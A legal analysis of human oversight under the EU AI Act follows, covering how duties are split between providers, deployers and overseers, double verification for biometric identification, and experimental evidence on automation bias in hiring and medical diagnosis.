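Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for deployers, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but doubt that this general duty clearly extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They also argue that the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) requires only passive observation, and suspension when a risk arises. On this reading, the only explicit oversight duty is to assign competent people. If they are right, the employer could appoint a good recruiter, ignore the sampling rule and still comply.

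This view is weaker than the opposite reading, which the wording of the final Act supports. The drafting history gives this view some support, since an explicit duty appeared in the leaked draft and again in Parliament's amendments, and was dropped both times.

Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to contain the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the employer to ensure that it uses the tool in accordance with those instructions. The employer therefore has to follow the oversight measures in the instructions, and no separate duty to implement them is needed. Article 26(1) also refers to paragraph 3, which concerns implementing the provider's oversight measures. That reference would be strange if the duty to follow the instructions did not cover oversight.

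Article 26(3) does not settle the matter alone, because it only preserves a freedom and does not create a duty. But the freedom is to organise the deployer's resources "for the purpose of implementing" the measures, which implies that the deployer will implement them. Article 27, which requires certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights, is worded in the same way. Article 27(1)(e), in the text that Eduverse reproduces, requires them to describe how they implement the oversight measures "according to the instructions for use".

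The non-binding reading would also weaken Article 14(3)(b), which allows the provider to meet part of its own obligation by specifying measures for the deployer to implement. If the deployer could ignore them, the provider's conformity assessment would rely on safeguards that nobody had to carry out. The Court of Justice generally avoids interpretations that deprive a provision of practical effect. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius already assumed that deployers, then called "users", would have to follow the provider's instructions on oversight, and criticised the proposal for requiring nothing more. Spain's supervisory agency also expects deployers to implement what the provider specifies.

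Gardhouse and colleagues' doubt about complex mechanisms is harder to dismiss, because Article 26(1) concerns how the employer uses the system. Reading a sample before closing a vacancy is plainly part of using a screening tool. But if the vendor also told customers to set up an appeals panel for rejected applicants or commission a yearly audit, an employer that did neither could argue that it still used the tool as instructed. Telling customers that they "may wish to consider" a measure is hardly an instruction, so the vendor's phrasing matters too.

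The Act also does not explain how far an employer may depart from a binding measure. Article 26(3) lets the employer decide who reads the sample and when, but it probably does not let the employer read 12 applications when the manual requires 20. If the employer instead has two recruiters independently read every application, that is better than the sampling rule but still departs from it. A strict authority could call this a breach, though it would not be worth pursuing.

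Vendors could also require too much. To protect itself, a vendor might instruct recruiters to read every application in full before looking at the ranking. Few employers that bought the tool would do that, so most would be in breach from the first day. The employer's best answer is that Article 14(3)(b) covers only measures that are appropriate for a deployer to implement. It is an open question whether the employer could use that argument in its own defence or only to complain about the vendor.

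No court has ruled on any of this. The guidelines the Commission still has to issue on Articles 8 to 15 may not help much, because the deployer's duty is in Article 26. In the meantime, an employer should treat the vendor's measures as binding, because it then complies on either reading.

### When the instructions require too little

If the vendor's manual says only that recruiters should exercise appropriate oversight, the employer cannot breach Article 26(1) by ignoring a measure that the manual does not contain. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius identified this weakness in 2021, and it remains. Vague instructions also narrow other duties. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that deployers monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so how much they must monitor depends on what the provider wrote.

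Whatever the manual contains, Article 26(2) still requires the employer to have a competent, trained recruiter with the power to override the ranking and enough time to use it. It does not prescribe procedures such as reading a random sample or hiding the scores, so a recruiter with plenty of time may spend it on the top of the list.

The employer doesn't have to check whether the manual is good enough. Public authorities must refuse to use a system that is missing from the EU database, but private employers have no such duty, and registration proves little about the quality of the instructions. If the manual is too thin, the vendor breaches Articles 13 and 14. But once the employer has reason to think that the tool may be dangerous even when recruiters follow the manual, it must report the risk and suspend use under Article 26(5). An employer that never looks for problems may not discover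 such a risk for a long time.

The Omnibus removed one obstacle for employers that want to check for bias. The new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems to process specially protected personal data, such as ethnic origin, health or religion, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An employer may, but does not have to, use it to test whether the ranking disadvantages applicants from an ethnic minority, which would be hard to do without knowing who they are. Comparing men with women does not depend on this provision, because sex is not a specially protected category. The employer may use the protected data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, and must delete it once the bias is corrected. It also may not give other parties access to the data, so it can tell the vendor what it found but cannot send the underlying records.

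The employer may also add its own safeguards, provided they do not conflict with the manual or change the system so much that the employer becomes its provider. A manual that lacks specific measures is easiest to deal with before the purchase, when the employer can still ask for them or choose another vendor. Commercial pressure may work against this, because a demanding manual, if it binds the customer, makes the product more expensive to use. An employer comparing two screening tools will notice that one takes 120 fewer hours of reading a year.

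## What the overseer can do and is answerable for

The Act requires the vendor and the employer to enable the recruiter to oversee the CV-screening tool, but it imposes no duties on the recruiter.

### A role without duties of its own

None of the twelve paragraphs of Article 26 puts an obligation on the overseer. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal analysis of oversight and fairness, calls these people "appointed overseers" and treats them as a separate category from providers and deployers because they act on the deployer's behalf.

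Suppose the recruiter invites the tool's top ten for every vacancy without reading a single application. A market surveillance authority could not find the recruiter in breach of the Act, so it would turn to the employer. The employer might answer that it chose an experienced recruiter, trained them, and gave them authority and time, as Article 26(2) requires. That would not be a complete defence, because Article 26(1) also requires measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions for use, and Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor the tool. If the logs had shown for a year that nobody opened the applications, the employer would find it hard to show that it had met these duties. If it noticed after a week and stepped in, perhaps nobody would have breached the Act, even though there was no real oversight of the tool that week.

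The recruiter still answers to the employer under their employment contract, and discrimination law and other national rules continue to apply. The employer may discipline a recruiter who ignores a written procedure, but it cannot use that procedure to transfer its own duties under the Act to the recruiter. A self-employed headhunter who buys the tool and works alone is both deployer and overseer, and has all the deployer's duties in Article 26.

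Corrêa and colleagues argue that only the deployer can specify the overseer's tasks, because it decides what part each person plays in working with the system. They also argue that the deployer's freedom to organise its resources under Article 26(3) comes with an obligation to identify and test those tasks before assigning them. The Act's text does not go that far, but an employer that has never defined the recruiter's task would struggle to show that the recruiter had the "necessary" training for it.

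A useful description of the task should state which applications the recruiter opens, what counts as a sign that the tool is failing, whether the recruiter may stop it alone, and who receives reports of problems. The employer must tell the vendor and the authority about a risk and suspend use of the tool. If the recruiter notices that the tool marks down everyone who has worked part-time but has nobody to tell, the employer may fail to do this. The Act does not settle whether the recruiter's knowledge counts as the employer's.

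### Users, decision-makers and overseers

A hiring manager who interviews five candidates sent by the recruiter relies on the tool's output but does not oversee the tool, so the employer doesn't have to give that manager the competence and authority that Article 26(2) requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where people and the system do the work, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and step in to reduce its risks. In its account, an organisation has to deliberately assign oversight to someone. The layers consist of roles, so one person can belong to both.

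The overseer is harder to separate from the person who takes each decision. People often describe both as a "human in the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

If a benefits office makes no payment until a clerk clicks "approve", the clerk is in the loop, even if they click without looking. If payments go out automatically unless the clerk vetoes them within a day, the clerk is on the loop. Baum and Laux place human oversight on the loop and require an overseer to be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene so as to substantially reduce its risks. The clerk who clicks without looking therefore isn't an overseer. A clerk who only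 reviews last month's payments may be one, but can correct only future payments.

Baum and Laux use this distinction to contrast the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They argue that Article 22, as worded, is about whether a human was present in the decision chain. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively. An organisation might therefore satisfy the wording of Article 22 by having a human rubber-stamp decisions, while a well-run system of correction under Article 14 could protect people better without a human approving every decision.

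The contrast is weaker once one looks at how authorities and courts apply Article 22. As Corrêa and colleagues recount, the EU's data protection authorities stated in 2018 that the human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. In its SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Corrêa and colleagues read the case as requiring human involvement that can influence the outcome. So Article 22 already rules out rubber-stamping. Complying with one article still doesn't prove compliance with the other, because Article 22 protects a person affected by a particular decision, while Article 14 regulates a product before anyone buys it.

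Nobody gets an interview until the recruiter sends an invitation, but the tool ranks everyone by itself, and the recruiter may or may not depart from the ranking. An applicant in 300th place, whose file nobody opens, is rejected by default without any person considering the application. The SCHUFA judgment gives that applicant an argument that the ranking was itself the decision.

Baum and Laux accept that one person may both run a process and oversee it, but they warn that running it takes away some of the critical distance that oversight needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes this conflict in hiring. An HR manager is supposed to invite only the best candidates, but as an overseer, the same person is supposed to reduce unfairness, which may mean inviting people who appear less suitable. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent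 overseer at a higher level, or designing the system to show where the decision-maker's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

The Act does not require employers to separate the roles of overseer and decision-maker. Article 14(4)(b) refers in particular to systems that provide recommendations for decisions people take, so it covers overseers who also decide. Baum and Laux do not claim to interpret the Act's terms, and their taxonomy is more useful for organising oversight than for proving compliance.

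### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who come from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
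- Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. The overseer wants to reduce risks while giving other interests their due.

On this account, oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets all four conditions. How fully the overseer must meet each one depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues compare their conditions with the final wording of Articles 14 and 26. Providers, deployers and overseers share control over each condition roughly as follows.

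| Condition | Who controls it | Article 14(4) | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Provider, through the functions it builds; deployer, through the authority it gives | Points (d) and (e), on overriding and stopping | Authority |
| Epistemic access | Provider, through explanations and instructions; deployer, through training and time; overseer, through expertise and effort | Points (a) to (c), on understanding, automation bias and interpretation | Competence and training; support can include time |
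| Self-control | Mainly deployer, through workload and job design; partly overseer | Point (b); Sterz and colleagues also count (d) and (e) | Not named, though support can include a manageable workload |
| Fitting intentions | Overseer; deployer, through targets and incentives | Hardly covered | Left out |

Either the provider or the deployer can deprive the overseer of causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. If the recruiter can add a low-ranked applicant to the shortlist but the hiring manager always interviews the tool's top five, the vendor's override works but has no effect on who is interviewed.

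Sterz and colleagues find a gap in how Article 14(4) covers epistemic access. It mentions the system's output but not its input, which may be just as important to understand. For example, a recruiter may know exactly what a score of 82 means but not notice that the tool never received the second page of the CV.

Self-control depends heavily on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. They list five technical features that can help overseers, such as intervention options and understandable outputs, and link all five to causal power or epistemic access. None supports self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on things like training, motivation and job design. If that is right, the provider can do little about half of what makes oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues do link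 self-control to the Act's stop button, but the overseer must still be alert enough to press it.

Their list is not exhaustive, though, and providers can help overseers stay attentive. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), describes software for airport X-ray screening that inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A vendor could likewise insert the fictional applications from its training exercise into the recruiter's everyday work. The employer would still decide how many applications the recruiter handles in a day.

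The Act has almost nothing on fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues explain that the text concerns actions and suggest that its penalties encourage people to comply. But those fines are aimed at operators, which include the employer but not the recruiter. It would be odd for an authority to inspect a recruiter's motives, but it can inspect the targets that shape them. The EDPS cites Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019 on the basis of automated income matching. Staff could in theory override the notices and understood enough to do so, but management told them to put volume before accuracy. An employer that pays recruiters by the number of vacancies they close creates a similar problem.

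The EDPS adopts the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues but replaces self-control with the agency to override the system when appropriate, which depends on the employer's attitude as well as the overseer's state of mind. It says individual operators should not be solely responsible for meeting the conditions, and asks organisations to provide stable contracts, healthy hours, enough time for each review and training that includes examples of the system's failures. It also recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on the system. The EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation, so none of this is binding, but an authority deciding what "necessary support" means in Article 26(2) could reasonably start with these recommendations.

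### Responsible on paper

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. On this account, a recruiter who gets 36 seconds per application is not morally responsible for the errors they miss, because they cannot know enough about most of the applications. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may follow other rules.

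An organisation may nevertheless treat the overseer as responsible. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University who wrote a 2026 commentary on Article 14, has studied this problem in public authorities. The university's *Human in the loop*, a summary of her work, describes civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the understanding or time to influence them. Fink calls this setting the human up for failure. The overseer takes the blame for errors they could not have prevented, and the organisation has less reason to fix the system. The EDPS also warns against using operators as scapegoats. It argues that if a controller misses an alert, investigators should ask why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts before asking why the controller did not act.

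Fear of blame can also stop an overseer from acting. The clause in the leaked draft that protected overseers from negative consequences would have addressed this, although it would not have given the recruiter a personal right. Without it, a recruiter punished for departing from the ranking has to rely on employment law, or on a regulator that enforces the requirement in Article 26(2) that overseers have the necessary authority.

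A Polish case cited by the EDPS suggests what the clause might have prevented. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the power to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Under Article 26(2), a ban on overrides would be hard to defend even without the leaked clause, but discouragement is harder to prove.

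The leaked clause would not have removed every pressure to agree with the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can make overseers more attentive, but that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they could explain the override well. The employer could reduce this effect by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the recruiter followed the ranking.

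Fink also questions what overseers are asked to do. She argues that oversight works best when an organisation defines its goals in advance and matches them to tasks that people perform well. People are not good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs. They can, however, give those affected an "ear", a procedural safeguard in which someone listens to them. A rejected applicant might explain that they spent a two-year gap in their CV caring for a parent. The recruiter can take that into account and reopen the file without finding fault in the tool.

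This is a good argument for giving the recruiter a phone number that applicants can use, but listening is not one of the five abilities in Article 14(4). Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer. Where it allows solely automated decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, it gives that person the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Listening also does little for an applicant who never learns that the tool misread their CV, so the employer still needs somebody to look for errors. Fink herself warns against relaxing other safeguards because a human is present.

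### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) sets an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule is part of the provider's design requirements, so the software might, for example, withhold a match from the case file until two people have logged in and confirmed it.

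According to Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people may come from one or more entities and may include the person operating the system, so one additional person can be enough. Automatic entries in the system's logs can be a sufficient record.

The Act does not define "separately". The EDPS distinguishes between a second person who reviews the first person's decision and two people who judge at the same time without knowing each other's view. The wording of Article 14(5) fits independent judgements better, since a second person who sees that the first has confirmed the match is likely to agree. But a provider could argue that two logged confirmations, one after the other, satisfy the recital.

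Under Baum and Laux's definitions, the two verifiers are in the loop, because no decision can follow without them. The Act nonetheless puts the verification requirement in its article on human oversight, another sign that its concept of oversight is broader than Baum and Laux's corrective one.

The double check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These fields probably account for much of the demand for such systems, and a false match in them can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Where a member state uses the exception, a border guard could act on a match that only one person has checked. Outside these fields, the rule would cover, for example, a stadium operator that compares visitors' faces with a list of banned fans, assuming data protection law allows this.

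For the police, Article 26(10) provides a partial substitute. When they use a biometric identification system to search recorded material for a person suspected or convicted of a crime, they need authorisation within 48 hours at the latest from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. They do not need it for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. Law enforcement authorities also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. These rules do not extend to border control or asylum as such.

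### Oversight in several layers

Having a second person check each case does not catch errors that are invisible in any single case. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide the oversight layer into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs before they do harm. Those in the systemic layer look at results over days or weeks and change the system, the task or the organisation. Those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual requirements. People in each layer can pass a problem to another layer that has the information or power to deal with it.

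At the employer, the recruiter would work in the real-time layer. Every month, the head of recruitment could compare how often the tool puts men and women among the top ten, and a compliance officer could check whether recruiters do the required sampling. If the head of recruitment finds a bias across fifty vacancies that is not visible in a single ranking, they could restrict the tool's use and alert the vendor, whose developers can change the model. This also partly addresses Baum and Laux's worry about a recruiter who both decides and oversees, since the people above the recruiter do not select candidates with the tool themselves.

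Adding overseers can also weaken oversight. Gaube and colleagues tested, on paper, a template for documenting these roles in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers because each could assume the other was checking. Article 14(5) could create the same risk for two people confirming a face match. The exercise suggests that the template helps organisations find gaps in their plans, but it did not measure whether layered oversight prevents more harm than a single well-supported overseer.

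The Act does not prescribe layers of oversight, and it is not obvious which of these people Article 26(2) covers. The head of recruitment probably counts as an overseer if the employer assigns them the monthly comparison, because Article 14(4)(a) includes monitoring for anomalies. They would then need training and support, as the recruiter does. A compliance officer who only checks that the sampling took place probably does not count. The vendor's developers work under the vendor's duties, and the employer cannot appoint them without the vendor's agreement.

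A firm with a single recruiter cannot fill three layers of oversight from its own staff. It could pay an outside specialist to review the tool's results every quarter, but someone at the firm would still need the authority to stop using the tool if the review found serious problems.

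## Automation bias and the mismatch between duty and control

Extra layers of oversight help little if automation bias affects the people in every layer. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, long before today's AI systems existed.

A recruiter shows automation bias by inviting a weak applicant because the screen shows a score of 82, or by passing over a strong one because it shows 35. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites a strict measure that counts only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then changed their mind because of a wrong output. This measure excludes a recruiter who would have misjudged the application anyway.

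Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. Researchers have studied it in experiments for decades, which makes it the best-documented case for testing how the Act divides oversight duties between provider and deployer.

### Who controls the causes

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 places this duty only on the vendor, who controls only some of the causes of automation bias that psychologists have identified. This follows the Act's product safety model, but the recruiter relies too much on the ranking while working in the employer's office and under the employer's deadlines. The table sorts the causes by who controls them and adds examples from CV screening.

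| Cause | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface and presentation of information | Provider | The score appears before the recruiter has read the CV |
| Instructions, including warnings | Provider | The manual does not mention that scores for foreign degrees are unreliable |
| Training | Deployer | Recruiters never practise on wrong scores |
| Workload and complexity of the task | Deployer | One recruiter has four hours for 400 applications |
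| Accountability for outcomes | Deployer | Recruiters must justify departures from the ranking but not agreement with it |
| Working environment and colleagues | Deployer | The hiring manager expects to see the tool's top five |
| Personal factors, such as tiredness or conscientiousness | Deployer, through selection and scheduling | The same person screens applications all day |

In practice, the boundary is less clear. Employers buy screening software to spend less time on applications, so a vendor that advertises large time savings also influences the workload. An employer influences the interface if the vendor lets customers choose whether to hide the score.

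Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible that deployers must also enable overseers to be aware of it, insofar as deployers control its causes. They reason that the "necessary" competence, training and support depend on what Article 14 expects an overseer to be able to do, which includes being aware of automation bias. This reasoning is convincing for training, but for workload the word "support" is a firmer basis, because a shorter queue may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

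The word "aware" also causes trouble for providers. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as just telling people that the bias exists. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider has to check whether its measures work. A provider can reasonably do that in trials with recruiters, but it can't guarantee that a recruiter will still be aware of the bias three years later, at the end of a long day of screening.

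The duty does not apply to tools that providers exempt from high-risk status under Article 6(3). Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may still defer to an exempt tool, such as one that only detects departures from earlier decision patterns. They suggest requiring providers to assess a tool against Article 14(4)(b) before claiming the exemption.

### Hiring with biased advice

Two large experiments tested whether people correct an AI that discriminates. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited through an online panel. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had matched their work histories for quality.

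Without AI, participants chose White and non-White candidates about equally often. When a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates for a well-paid job, participants chose mostly White candidates about 90% of the time, compared with about 9% when it recommended only the non-White candidates. A subtler simulated bias, modelled on three real language models, favoured White candidates in 74% of recommendations for well-paid jobs, and participants favoured them in 75% of their choices. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

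The system's vendor could have prevented this by removing the bias. The person at the screen could hardly have done so, because the candidates were equally good, so no single choice was wrong. An employer could have found the pattern by comparing choices across many vacancies. Employers also set time limits, but the limit alone does not explain the result, since the same participants chose evenly in four minutes without AI.

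Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a short test of unconscious associations before screening. Employers could do the same, and similar tests are used in workplace bias training. The test shifted choices by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Members of the public would probably not qualify as overseers under Article 26(2), but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes a summer 2023 experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task.

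One group decided alone, and another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The third group followed its AI as readily as the second group followed the fair one, but neither followed closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But this weak influence still changed who got the job. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

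The two experiments probably had such different results because the American candidates were equally good, so the recommendation was one of the few things that set them apart, while the European applicants also differed in education, income and interview score.

The warning is the most useful detail for Article 14(4)(b), because a cautious vendor might put a similar notice on the screen. People who read it relied on their system no less than people who were told theirs was fair. The experiment can't isolate the warning's effect, because nobody used the generic AI without it.

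A provider could have prevented the shift against women by leaving gender out of the hiring model, but removing gender and nationality lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 85%. The follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 professionals pointed to factors that an employer controls. The participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

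### Training, experience and the screen

Medical trials show how people handle fluent written advice from a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

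Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

A hospital with such staff would have done much of what Article 26(2) requires. The physicians were qualified, trained and free to ignore the advice, and they had about 12 minutes per case, compared with 36 seconds for the overworked recruiter. Only the provider could have removed the errors from the advice. The training may still have helped, since both groups had received it and untrained physicians might have done worse.

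Experience offers some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its suggestions were right for the first ten images, which established trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital can therefore lower the risk by assigning senior radiologists, but it can't remove it.

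A more accurate system may make its overseers less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If that holds for CV screening, a vendor that improves its model leaves recruiters with fewer errors to find, and so less practice in finding them. Mixing fictional applications with wrong scores into everyday work could counteract this.

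The most encouraging result comes from a change to the interface. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating derived from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

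A provider could build in a signal like that, but a hospital that buys closed software usually could not. The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped. The physicians may also have simply shifted their trust to the traffic light, in which case they would miss whatever it missed.

Explanations have a more mixed record. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW, reports an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which more participants recognised that an algorithm was biased when they had a simple explanation of it. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. A link from each score to the relevant passage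 in the original CV might therefore help a recruiter more than a paragraph explaining why the model gave a score of 82.

Giving overseers more time is the employer's most obvious option, but the evidence on time is unsettled too. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds that earlier studies disagree about time pressure and suggests that its effect depends on the task. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload as a cause of automation bias, but this research doesn't yet show how many minutes per application would be enough.

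### Sensitivity and threshold

An overseer may miss an error because they can't tell that the output is wrong, or because they have doubts and don't act on them. Signal detection theory, a model from psychology, separates these two causes. A simple accuracy figure combines how well people distinguish two situations with how cautiously they respond, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains.

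*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to overseers, whose task is to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. Sensitivity is how well they can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Before overseers can detect unfair outputs, somebody has to choose a standard of fairness.

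To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the CV-screening tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The recruiter flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, and changes everything they flag. They catch 30 errors, miss 20 and overturn 95 good outputs.

To calculate sensitivity, written d', convert each rate into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, and subtract:

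d' = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

A recruiter who flagged right and wrong outputs equally often would have a d' of zero. The threshold, written c, uses the same two z-scores:

c = −0.5 × [z(0.60) + z(0.10)] ≈ 0.5

A higher c means that the recruiter needs more evidence before flagging anything.

In this example, oversight raises the number of wrong results from 50 to 115, because the recruiter misses 20 errors and adds 95 new ones. Oversight is still worth having if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as an overturned good output. The table shows the effect of changing one input.

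| Situation | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | d' | c | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good outputs overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 95 |
| Recruiter defers more to the tool | 30% | 2% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 15 | 35 | 19 |
| Recruiter doubts the tool more | 76% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 38 | 12 | 190 |
| Recruiter detects errors better | 80% | 4% | 2.6 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 38 |
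| Tool makes 10 errors instead of 50 | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 99 |

A recruiter who defers more to the tool may still tell good outputs from bad ones as well as before, but need more evidence to contradict it. An employer can cause this by requiring a report for every override, and a vendor by putting the score first on the screen. Automation bias can also make the recruiter worse at telling good outputs from bad ones, if the recruiter stops opening the applications.

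The vendor can improve detection by marking CVs that the tool could not fully read, and the employer can do so by choosing experienced recruiters and training them on the tool's typical mistakes. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, which must be accessible, observable and timely.

Only the provider can reduce the model's errors, and doing so cuts the number the recruiter misses from 20 to 4. But a recruiter whose habits stay the same still overturns about 100 good outputs, and only 6 of their 105 flags are correct.

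*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured how an interface changes the amount of evidence people need to reach a judgment. In the experiment, 290 people in the United Kingdom judged whether sets of 16 words contained a certain theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI gave recommendations, people needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present, and the shift was largest when it added explanations and uncertainty cues. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a vendor that tested only accuracy would have missed the change. People who knew more about the task were better at telling sets with the theme from sets without it, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they needed.

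One version offered no recommendation and let people explore the evidence themselves. Their threshold for accepting a theme stayed close to that of people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 with only a recommendation. If a vendor chooses the slower design, the employer pays for the extra time. However, Benk and Miller used word puzzles, which are very different from recruitment, and did not measure how readily people flagged the AI's errors.

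### Doubting too much

In the invented example, the recruiter who doubts the tool more catches 8 more errors but also overturns 95 more good outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that Article 14(4)(b) will push providers to encourage such doubt. To prove compliance, a vendor could add a warning to every score that it may be wrong. The resulting mistakes would harm the employer and the applicants who lose an interview. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the legislators may have preferred occasional human error to giving machines more power over decisions.

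There is evidence that people also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Walter cites Stevenson and Doleac, who found that if judges had followed an algorithm's recommendations, they would have locked up considerably fewer people without reducing public safety.

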